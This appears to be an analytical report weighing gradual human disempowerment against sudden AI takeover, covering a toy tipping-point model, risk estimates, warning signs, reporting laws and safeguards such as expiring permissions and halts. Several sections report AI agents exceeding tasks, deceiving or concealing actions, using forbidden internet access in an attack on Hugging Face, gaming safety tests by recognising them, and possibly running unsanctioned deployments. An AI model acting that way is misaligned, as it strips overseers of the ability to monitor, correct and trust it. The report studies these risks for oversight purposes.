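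The term *x* makes the ability reinforce itself. People who can correct AI systems train others and find faults that justify their jobs. When *x* is below zero, the same term pushes the ability further down, because too few skilled people remain to train others. The term −*x*³ keeps *x* from rising or falling without limit.

Suppose *a* starts at 0 and *x* at 1, where the two sides balance and *x* stays constant. If *a* falls slowly, *x* falls too, reaching 0.58 when *a* is about −0.385. Below that value of *a*, there is no balance point near 0.58, and *x* drops to about −1.15. The final cut in support can cause this collapse even if it is no larger than the earlier ones.

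Reversing that cut doesn't restore the old situation. Even if *a* returns to 0, *x* only climbs to −1. For *x* to jump back up, society would have to raise *a* to about +0.385, well above the level at which the system once worked. If society couldn't raise it that far, the result would be lock-in.

Shocks become more dangerous near the edge. The table shows the largest sudden loss of *x* that society would recover from, and how long it would take to recover from a small loss.

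| Outside pressure *a* | Ability *x* | Recovers from any sudden loss smaller than | Recovery time after a small loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 (the baseline) |
| −0.20 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 1.5 times the baseline |
| −0.30 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 2.3 times |
| −0.38 | 0.63 | 0.11 | 11 times |

A cyberattack that reduced *x* by 0.5 would cause a temporary setback at *a* = 0 but a collapse at *a* = −0.30. A shock can therefore cause the jump well before *a* reaches −0.385, much as Christiano expected the breakdown to come during a crisis.

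The equation illustrates a possibility and is not evidence that society works this way. The jump comes from the self-reinforcing term. With d*x*/d*t* = *a* + 1 − *x* instead, *x* would fall smoothly to about 0.62 at the same pressure and recover as soon as the pressure eased. Nobody has measured *x*. Sienicki and Sienicki use a similar idea, the gap between what AI can do and society's capacity to control it, and they warn that neither quantity has an agreed measure. The unit of time is arbitrary, so the drop could take three weeks or 20 years. The equation also doesn't include an AI system with goals. It describes people losing the ability to correct AI, after which AI systems might or might not take control.

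### Which danger should come first

The main argument for concentrating on takeover is that it could happen before the slow harms fully develop. Christiano now believes the danger is close. In his September 2026 *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he wrote that rapid acceleration could lead to "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He put the risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years.

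His reason is that AI may soon do all AI research. OpenAI has predicted that this might be possible within 18 months, and Christiano thinks it could easily take anywhere from several months to several years. He writes that within six months of that point, AI methods could improve more than they have in the nearly ten years since researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He adds that recent incidents show AI agents undermining human control in practice. In 2019 he mostly described a sudden breakdown in a society that already used AI widely. He wrote then that faster progress, which he now fears, would make such wide use less likely to come before a breakdown.

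Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, gave a somewhat later date on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He said AI would probably fully automate AI research around 2030 or 2031, and would then outperform people at every job within about another year.

This makes the slow danger less likely to mature, but not negligible. How much less likely depends on the yearly risk of a sudden loss of control and on how long disempowerment takes to become permanent. Christiano's estimates imply a risk of about 6 percent a year in the second and third years. If that rate continued and disempowerment took 20 years to become permanent, there would be a 29 percent chance of getting that far without a sudden loss of control. At 1 percent a year, the chance would be 82 percent. But AI that improved fast enough to take over would also replace workers faster. If disempowerment took seven years, which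 is within the range Benjamin Todd suggested, the chance would be 65 percent even at 6 percent a year.

The opposing argument is that preventing a sudden takeover would not remove the slow danger. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues in an interview with Robert Wiblin that people could lose control of the future even if AI systems faithfully followed their operators' goals. On this view, better alignment makes gradual disempowerment more likely to be the danger people face.

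*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that the most convincing versions of the slow danger either rely on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power. If so, work on alignment and on preventing power grabs would address most of the danger. One commenter on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues similarly suggested that it may be better to work directly on the conditions that prevent disempowerment, because their failure would be catastrophic in many other scenarios too.

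If AI research really is close to full automation, the case for putting takeover first over the next few years is fairly strong. But the slow danger can't necessarily wait, because some dependence on AI will be hard to undo later, as in the hospital example, and the same dependence would help a misaligned system take control. An organisation that keeps the ability to work without AI reduces both risks. Efforts to protect people's incomes or votes have less effect on the risk of takeover, so they compete more directly with efforts to prevent one.

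### What the probability estimates measure

Recent estimates mostly don't separate the two dangers. They also count different outcomes, so a higher number doesn't always mean a more pessimistic forecaster.

| Who made the estimate | Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | More than 10% within ten years | AI kills all humans |
| Christiano, September 2026 | 4% within one year, 15% within three | Catastrophic loss of control |
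| Median expert on a forecasting panel, May–June 2026 | By 2050, 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid | An AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years |
| Duvenaud, August 2025 | 70–80% by 2100 | The destruction of much of what humanity values |

Hubinger gave his figure on social media, in support of a colleague who had just resigned from Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as adding that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He is concerned about future systems, and Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* reports that he called the risk from existing models low.

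Hubinger's estimate doesn't distinguish a takeover within weeks from a collapse after years of growing dependence, or killing by AI acting alone from killing by people using AI. It also leaves out permanent disempowerment in which people survive, which is the central outcome in the slow account. Someone could agree with his number and still think most of the danger is slow. The number is a personal judgement, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to determine such odds.

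Christiano's estimate is the closest of the four to a figure for sudden takeover, because he describes a danger from rapid acceleration. But he calls it an overall risk and doesn't say how much of it would come from anything slower. He offers the numbers only as a rough indication of how big he thinks the problem is.

The panel's estimates, collected by the Forecasting Research Institute, were based on deaths, so a bloodless loss of human influence would not count, whether it took a month or 50 years. The median expert also gave a 62 percent chance of a smaller disaster by 2050, defined as an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Forecasters most often expected such a disaster to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, which would fit the hidden dependencies described in the slow account. Asked about democracy,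 the median expert gave about a 25 percent chance that two of the eight largest democratic economies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress was rapid. Most citizens of those countries would lose influence, but to human rulers rather than to AI.

Clarke and Martin's *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* summarises a survey of safety and governance researchers that separated the scenarios. The median researcher gave each of the five named scenarios between 10 and 12.5 percent, but individual answers varied greatly. Of the 135 researchers asked, 75 replied. The results are over five years old, and they show only how likely the researchers thought each cause was compared with the others.

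*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives one of the few direct comparisons, a guess that total human disempowerment under solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as the alternatives. Readers can make their own comparison with a tool that Herrington introduced in 2026 in *We made a map of the doom debate*. It lets them assign a probability to each route to catastrophe and see how much the total depends on each assumption.

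If one danger can lead to the other, adding their probabilities can overstate the total risk. For someone who assigns 10 percent to slow disempowerment and 10 percent to takeover, the total could be anywhere from 10 to 20 percent. It would be 20 percent if the two never happened together, and 10 percent if every takeover grew out of disempowerment and all disempowerment ended in takeover.

### Observations that would favour one account

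Reward hacking doesn't help much to decide between the accounts, because both predict it. Outages and rapid economic growth are also compatible with either. Some other observations would be more informative:

- **An agent hides a long-term goal that has nothing to do with its task.** This would favour the takeover account and count heavily against Barak's view that misalignment is bounded.
- **AI automates AI research, and progress speeds up only modestly.** If experiments and computing power kept the pace down, people would have longer to respond, and a larger share of the remaining risk would be slow. A year's progress in a few weeks would favour the takeover account.
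- **An organisation tries to stop using a harmful AI system and fails, although the system does nothing to resist.** This would support the slow account's claim that dependence alone can take away control.
- **AI systems reliably do what their owners intend, but most people still lose income and political influence.** This would favour the slow account, or the related worry about a few people holding power.
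- **AI systems in unrelated organisations start breaking rules at the same time, during a crisis that weakens oversight.** This would support Christiano's view that slow change leads to a sudden breakdown. Investigators would first have to rule out a shared fault, for example by restoring oversight in a test and checking whether the systems behaved well again.

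## Warning signs to watch for under each account

If an organisation tries and fails to stop using a harmful AI system, it learns too late how much it depends on AI. Governments and companies could measure earlier signs of both slow, incentive-driven risk and sudden takeover. All of these signs can change for harmless reasons, and some can look reassuring while the danger grows.

### Decisions that nobody reviews

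If the slow account is right, people will review a shrinking share of the decisions that matter. The measured share depends on whether it is based on the number of decisions or on something else, such as the money involved. Suppose a bank lends £1 million to each of 100 companies after a person checks the application, and lends £10,000 to each of 900 customers automatically. The bank made 90 percent of the loans without human review, but those loans were only 8 percent of the money it lent, and it could honestly publish either figure.

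Both figures also count a reflexive click as a review. As Sienicki and Sienicki argue, people can delegate decisions without losing their influence if they can still challenge those decisions. It may therefore be more useful to measure how often customers who challenge a decision get a person to reconsider it, and how often that person changes it. If reviewers rarely change anything, either the AI is usually right or the reviewers are deferring to it.

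### How long recovery takes without AI

A hospital can find out how much it depends on an AI tool by switching the tool off and timing how long staff take to restore the service without it. The hospital should then compare that time with how long its patients can wait. Five days might be acceptable for billing but not for the pharmacy. Sharma and colleagues apply a similar standard to individuals, rating a person's reliance on AI partly by how well that person functions without it.

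Drills can make a hospital look better prepared than it is. Managers may hold them on a quiet Sunday, warn the staff in advance, or count the service as restored when it can handle only 60 percent of the usual patients. If ten hospitals all plan to hire the same 30 temporary workers, each can pass its own drill, but the plans will fail if all ten lose the AI tool on the same day.

The trend across drills can reveal more than any single result. If recovery under similar conditions takes two hours one year, five the next and 14 the year after, dependence is probably growing, even if every drill meets a one-day target. Slower recovery can also mean that a self-reinforcing system is near a tipping point, though a hospital that has taken on more patients would also recover more slowly.

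### Three suppliers and one cloud

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of companies' market shares. If three AI suppliers have 50, 30 and 20 percent of a market, the index is

50² + 30² + 20² = 3,800.

A monopoly scores 10,000, and the 2023 US merger guidelines treat any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

If all three suppliers run on one cloud provider, the index for that layer is 100², or 10,000. A regulator who looked only at the AI suppliers would see three competitors and miss that a failure at the provider could stop all of them. A market with many small companies can be even more misleading. Ten companies with 10 percent each give an index of only 1,000, but if eight resell one model and two resell another, the index for models is 6,800.

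A high score isn't always dangerous. Customers who could leave a monopoly within an hour have less to fear from its failure than customers who would need a year to leave one of three suppliers. A regulator would therefore need to know both the market shares at each layer and how long switching takes.

### Labour's share of income

US employees receive roughly half of gross domestic income as pay and benefits, and that share has declined since about 1970.

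Kulveit and colleagues would expect labour's share to fall, since they describe it gradually approaching zero while the economy grows. They also wrote that it had stayed around 60 percent of US gross domestic product for over a century. That figure comes from a different measure, which includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their work, so the ten-point difference is not a sudden drop.

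Labour's share of national income can fall for reasons other than AI, such as rising rents or profits, companies moving factories abroad, or a few firms becoming powerful enough to raise their prices. It fell in the United States during the 2000s, before AI could have replaced many workers. A lower share also doesn't necessarily mean lower pay. If national income grows from 100 to 110 and total pay grows from 50 to 52, labour's share falls from 50 to about 47 percent, although workers earn 4 percent more.

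Labour's share of income can also stay level while most workers lose bargaining power, because it includes the very high pay of a few AI researchers. A fall in training may be an earlier sign, since Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and workers to stop investing in skills they think AI will soon replace. If apprenticeships and junior jobs declined much faster in occupations exposed to AI than in similar but less exposed ones, that would be stronger evidence than a national average.

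### Tests for dangerous abilities

The most direct warning sign of a sudden takeover is an AI system with the necessary abilities, such as being able to break into the AI Security Institute's hardest test network. Tests like this measure a model's abilities but don't show what it would choose to do. They can overstate the danger if nobody is defending the network, or understate it if the testers don't find the tools and instructions that get the best results from the model.

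*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how nuclear inspectors measured neutrons to distinguish a banned Russian missile from a permitted one that looked identical. It notes that AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful outcomes in advance.

Developers also test whether models behave well when given a chance to cheat or deceive. A good result is reassuring only if a dangerous model would probably have failed, and such a model might pass if it could tell that it was being tested. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for companies with the most advanced models, includes this possibility in its definition of deception.

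Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. A safe model always passes a safety test, while a dangerous one that can't recognise the test passes 20 percent of the time. A pass then lowers the chance of danger from 10 to about 2 percent. If a dangerous model would recognise half of all tests and always pass those, a pass lowers the chance only to about 6 percent. If it would recognise every test, the chance stays at 10 percent, however many tests the model passes.

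A failure would still be strong evidence of a problem, so these tests are better at finding dangerous models than at confirming that a model is safe. Records of how models behave in ordinary work can help, because they don't depend on a model mistaking a test for real use.

### How far AI research is automated

AI that does AI research could leave people less time to respond to a takeover, so the share of that research done by AI is another possible warning sign. AI writes at least 75 percent of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). In March, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reported a figure of 50 percent for Google.

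Anthropic also reported that, as of August 2026, Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's research and development. Claude leads a task when it completes most of the work from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result.

The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to the share of research it does, because AI may write the routine parts while people still choose the experiments. It is also hard to say what level of automation would be too high. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey in which 14 of 25 AI researchers ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk, but respondents doubted that anyone could define a useful limit. One thought that the more concrete a limit was, the less it would have to do with the danger.

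Chan and colleagues recommend tracking the *oversight gap*, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen the gap by producing more work to check, or narrow it by leaving detailed logs and helping with the checks. Suppose a company needs to review 1,000 changes a week and reviews 800. AI then raises the number of changes to 5,000, and better tools let staff review 4,000. The company still reviews 80 percent, but the number of unreviewed changes has risen from 200 to 1,000.

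Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures because none is reliable alone. They would be particularly concerned if a company used AI for more high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in the AI's work.

People may review all of the work without understanding it. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." They also found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code while people wrote fewer review comments per line. Reviewers may be paying less attention, but better code would also need fewer comments. Bodkin and colleagues propose a more direct test, in which independent auditors ask the people responsible for a piece of research to explain it without help from AI.

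Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on automation, but Bodkin and colleagues found that neither had proposed a level at which it would limit its use of AI in research.

### The 44 incidents

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. According to METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 18 came from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. In 25 of the incidents, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone or concealed what it had done. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

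None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident in the collection. But an agent that did erase the evidence would be less likely to appear there, and METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

The total also doesn't measure how often agents misbehave. METR found more than 100 cases of cheating in its own tests but included only those that seemed most interesting. Of the 24 public incidents, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from OpenAI, which may be because Anthropic publishes more rather than because its models behave worse. METR's count, unlike Gray Swan's cheating rates, also lacks a total number of runs. If the count doubled in a year while companies ran three times as many agents, the rate would fall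 by a third.

Changes in the severity of incidents would be more informative than changes in their number. METR highlights incidents that came close to what an agent would need for a minimal *rogue deployment*, in which agents run without their developer's permission. Keeping one running against a determined effort to shut it down appears to be well beyond the abilities METR has observed. A single incident in which an agent kept one running despite such an effort would be more worrying than another 44 like those in the collection.

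The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically. That would make it easier to compare one year with the next.

### A thousand false alarms

Companies can also monitor agents while they work, but when dangerous behaviour is rare, most alarms will be false. Suppose 10 out of a million agent runs are dangerous, and a detector catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless runs. It gives 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so less than 1 percent of alarms are real. If each alarm takes 15 minutes to check, one person needs about six weeks to check them all.

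This many false alarms can cause the same fatigue as constant approval requests. A second detector helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it keeps 90 percent of the true alarms and only 1 percent of the false ones, about 8 true and 10 false alarms remain, but the company misses about two of the ten dangerous runs instead of one.

Dangerous agents are much easier to find when many misbehave at once than when only a few do, because a larger share of alarms is real. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. If 700 runs in a million were dangerous, the first detector would raise 630 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so almost 40 percent of alarms would be real.

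### What companies have to report

Governments can miss even a clear warning if companies don't have to report it. Aviation has had strict reporting rules for much longer than AI. Under EU Regulation 376/2014, pilots, engineers and air traffic controllers must report many kinds of event that could pose a significant risk to safety, even if nobody was hurt. It also protects most people from punishment for honest mistakes they report.

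The table compares these rules with three sets of AI rules. The rules for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or power supply, come from the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the EU's AI Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Californian rules come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

| | What triggers a report | Deadline | Near misses |
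|---|---|---|---|
| **EU aviation** | Events that may pose a significant risk to safety | 72 hours for staff, then 72 hours for their organisation | Included |
| **EU high-risk AI systems** | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most others | Not included |
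| **EU code for the most advanced models** | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | As above, with 5 days for cybersecurity breaches | Only as background to a serious incident |
| **California, the most advanced models** | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Only deception that materially increases catastrophic risk |

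The EU's duty to report incidents involving high-risk systems has little effect yet, because the rules that define those systems don't apply until December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* lists incident reporting among the delayed obligations. The Commission still had not published its final guidance on these reports in July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The EU's rules for the most advanced models already apply, and companies can choose to follow the code as a way to comply with them.

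The deadlines for reporting AI incidents start when a company discovers one, so a company that monitors its systems poorly may report late without breaking the rules. In late May, OpenAI staff saw an agent using the forbidden message board, but they did not connect the tests to the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July. Under the code's five-day limit, a report would have been due on 25 July, about two months after the first sign. California's rules might not have covered the incident. Because no one was hurt, it would probably have counted only if the agents had used deception to get around OpenAI's controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

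The public will learn little from individual Californian reports, because the law exempts them from public records requests. The law also requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to produce an anonymised summary every year from January 2027.

Most of the harms in the slow account fall outside the AI rules. California counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. A hundred separate failures that each seriously injured 40 people would hurt 4,000 people without reaching that threshold. In the EU, an infrastructure failure that engineers repaired after a week might not count as irreversible, so a company might have to report it only if it also caused another listed harm.

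The EU rules do cover some gradual harms, such as an AI system that unlawfully discriminates against job applicants for years. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* adds that the draft guidance treats a significant drop in accuracy as a possible malfunction, but a company would have to report the drop only if it led to one of the listed harms. If a hospital lost the ability to work without AI, or a whole market came to depend on one cloud provider, no one would have to report it until something failed.

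Aviation regulators have detected a gradual loss of skill. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration told airlines that data from normal flights as well as accidents showed pilots making more errors when they flew by hand, and it encouraged more manual flying. The EU's AI Act provides for companies to monitor AI systems after sale, but to find out when a system needs correcting, not whether its users could still do the work without it.

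## Protective measures and where they conflict

US aviation regulators responded to pilots' fading manual skills by calling for more flying by hand. Most remedies for the slow harms of AI are similarly ordinary, and banks, engineers and hospitals tried many of them before AI agents existed. Preventing a sudden takeover is harder because the AI system may work around its safeguards. Some measures that reduce one danger also increase the other.

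### Permissions that expire

Security engineers have long recommended *least privilege*, giving each program only the access its task requires. An agent that summarises one meeting would start with access only to that meeting's recording, and someone would have to choose to give it more. People tend to leave defaults alone, so many organisations would probably keep the agent's access limited.

Expiry dates use the same habit to limit autonomy. If an agent's permission to pay invoices lapses after 90 days, the company gets the decision back without having to act. Utah's 12-month permission for Nolla works this way, as do the digital certificates that prove a website is genuine. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues these certificates for free, made its standard ones last 90 days, partly so that a stolen one would soon stop working.

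Expiry can itself cause failures. In December 2018 an expired certificate in Ericsson's network software cut off mobile data for tens of millions of people, including customers of the British operator O2. Many websites now renew their certificates automatically to avoid such outages. Renewing an AI agent's autonomy automatically would defeat the purpose of expiry, because nobody would reconsider whether the agent should keep it.

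A company with 200 agents that each have ten permissions would need about 167 hours every 90 days to spend five minutes reconsidering each permission. That is roughly a month's work for one person, who might well start approving everything. If only the most dangerous tenth of the permissions expired, the reviews would take about two days.

### Lists of components and suppliers

In December 2021, researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a free component that many programs use to record events. Some organisations needed weeks to find out whether they had Log4j, because it came inside products they had bought. A *software bill of materials*, which lists a program's components, makes this search much faster. For an AI product, the list would include the model, its version and the cloud provider that runs it.

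A list of an organisation's purchases does not show who came to rely on them. A hospital's list, for example, would not show that its pharmacy relies on AI summaries. To find such users, the hospital could record which departments open the summaries, or withhold them for an hour and see who complains.

The European Union has gone furthest with financial firms. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and others to keep a register of their contracts for technology services. Firms must also consider whether they depend too heavily on one supplier, plan how to leave any supplier that supports a critical function, and test their continuity plans every year.

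Regulators combine the registers to find suppliers that matter to the whole financial system. Their first list, from November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. None was a specialist AI developer. EU supervisors can inspect the listed companies and recommend changes. A company that refuses to cooperate with an inspection can face daily penalties of up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months.

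But the supervisors cannot force a supplier to follow their recommendations. As a last resort, national regulators can tell banks to stop using that supplier, but this threat is hard to carry out if the banks have no alternative. Good registers are also hard to produce. In a 2024 trial with about 1,000 financial firms, only 6.5 percent of the registers passed all 116 data quality checks, although half of the rest failed fewer than five.

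### A second supplier

A company with two suppliers can keep working when one fails, provided the other can take on the extra work. If the two share the work equally, each must be able to double its output. With three suppliers, each must be able to raise its output by 50 percent, and with five, by 25 percent. The company pays for that spare capacity and for connecting and testing every supplier's product, so adding suppliers does not always save money or make the company safer.

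A backup plan that works for one company can fail if a whole industry adopts it. If ten banks share a main supplier and have all chosen the same backup, the backup may be too overloaded to function when the main supplier fails.

Suppliers can also make the same mistakes. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote programs to the same specification. The programs were very reliable on average, but at least two failed on 1,255 of a million tests, far more than if their failures had been independent. There is even less reason to expect independent failures from AI suppliers that share a model or training data.

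### Practice without AI

*Fallback capacity* is the ability to keep an essential service running when its AI is switched off or fails. Drills measure this capacity and help maintain it. For example, Netflix built Chaos Monkey, a program that switches off some of the company's servers at random during working hours, when engineers are available to fix whatever breaks. Because engineers expect these shutdowns, they build services that can survive the loss of a server.

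Skills are harder to restore than servers. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation, which uses the sun and stars, in the late 1990s, when satellite navigation seemed to have replaced it. The academy resumed the lessons in 2015 because an enemy might disable the satellites. It could do so because there were still textbooks and people who knew the method.

Drills that switch off the AI do the most harm when the AI is good. In the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, the less experienced doctors found growths in about 3 fewer patients per 100 after losing the AI. If that difference is real, a clinic with 1,000 patients that switched the AI off one day in 20 would find growths in one or two fewer patients. The clinic could run drills only on low-risk patients, but it would then learn less about how its doctors would cope in a real outage.

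### Automatic halts

On 6 May 2010, US share indexes fell by more than 5 percent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The fall in the main stock-index futures contract ended after the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return. US regulators then introduced five-minute pauses for individual shares whose price moved by 10 percent within five minutes. They also tightened the market-wide rules, under which all trading now stops for 15 minutes after a fall of 7 or 13 percent and for the rest of the day after 20 percent. The market-wide rules stopped trading four times in March 2020.

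A badly chosen threshold can make a panic worse. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused stock trading when the market moved 5 percent and closed it for the rest of the day at 7 percent. The two limits were so close that investors rushed to sell before the market shut, and regulators suspended the system within a week.

A company could stop its purchasing agent in the same way whenever the agent spends five times its normal hourly amount. This would catch a runaway loop of orders, but not agents that shift a country's planting by 1 percent a year. A pause also helps only if somebody can use it to check the orders. Traders can do this in five minutes, but a supermarket that no longer employs buyers would have nobody to do it, so the pause would only interrupt deliveries.

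### Liability and insurance

A penalty can make careful behaviour profitable, as in the two-firm game, but a company cannot pay more than it has. Compulsory insurance partly solves this. Every US nuclear plant must carry about $500 million of cover, and if an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a pool of about $16 billion. Each operator therefore has a financial reason to care how safely the others run their plants.

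The same law caps what the operators owe, so the public could bear the cost of a larger accident. An AI pool of $16 billion would cover about 0.3 percent of the damage from the $5 trillion cyberattack in Dean Ball's example.

Insurers also need to be willing to sell the cover. Since January 2026, standard US policy wording has included optional clauses that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Insurers use past losses to price risks, and they have few such losses for AI.

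EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a revised law under which makers of defective software, including AI, must pay for injuries and certain other damage even if they weren't negligent. This could deter some careless design, but it does little about dependence, because a hospital that slowly loses the ability to work without AI hasn't been injured by a defective product.

Amodei wants companies to remain liable even if they have complied with AI safety laws, but he thinks liability is not enough by itself, according to a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees on both points. One limit of liability is that no court could make a company compensate people for a catastrophe that nobody survived.

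### Six weeks or three days

The most direct protection against a takeover is to build dangerous systems more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, argued that AI companies should slow down so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In November, Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January.

Amodei said Anthropic was delaying pretraining by six weeks to improve the model's alignment and better protect its *weights*, the numbers that make up a model and that a thief could copy. He said no incident had prompted the delay (*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety projects (*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Rojas, 2026). Amodei added that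 the delay could last longer if progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory (*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson, 2026).

Amodei considers a six-week delay very substantial, since leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this may be a slight underestimate. The two figures are compatible because the six-week delay applies to one training run, while the rest of Anthropic's research continues.

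Neither figure measures how much the delay reduces risk. If Anthropic used the six weeks to stop thieves from copying its model, the risk would fall even if the model's abilities developed on schedule. But outsiders can't easily verify how it used the time. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might just have reached a natural break between training runs.

Anthropic will also experiment with a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research into making AI more capable. Amodei has proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect on the arrival of superintelligence, while Lifland estimated it for two earlier milestones.

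| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | Delay before AI automates nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay before superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The delays are modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland also assumes the company applies the wait to every improvement.

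Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not gain the extra year or two he had hoped for. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and thinks Amodei is offering to slow down to 85.

Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China, because he expects alignment to take many years. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. The two also disagree about method. Amodei prefers to block new models until their safeguards catch up, because this rewards companies for making safer technology. Lifland prefers to limit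 the computing power companies use for AI research. Inspectors could probably measure computing power more easily than judge whether a model is safe, but a limit would slow careful and careless companies alike.

Any company that slows down alone risks falling behind, as in the two-firm game. *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies in July 2026, describes this pressure and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research.

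### Who can stop a suspect run

OpenAI has also accepted delays. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused some training on its latest models, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August. It also quarantined the weights of the research model behind most of the attack. The company says this work came at significant cost.

OpenAI has also changed its internal rules so that when its monitoring software raises one of the most severe alerts, on-call staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, and it eventually wants software to stop the most serious cases automatically.

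In late May, a team noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access, but the agents carried on. The 30-minute rule reverses the default that failed then by making doubt a reason to stop. An agent that can delete a file in under a second could still do a lot in thirty minutes, but that is short compared with the day or more of warning that OpenAI thinks its monitoring would have given in July.

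The rule will be harder to follow when a false alarm would interrupt an expensive run just before a competitor's launch, because the person who has to stop the run works for the company that would lose money.

### Assessors inside the companies

Outside assessors are less exposed to that pressure. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that assessors need to work inside AI companies, because testing only the finished model would have missed the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development. A dangerous model might also behave well if it recognised that it was being tested, and much of the risk depends on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings.

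Anthropic has given six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. They can publish their conclusions without the company's approval, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. But Anthropic can make them remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially.

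A disagreement over numbers shows how access to private reports can help. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR could read, and said there that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. The public statement was defensible, but "roughly two" would have been more informative.

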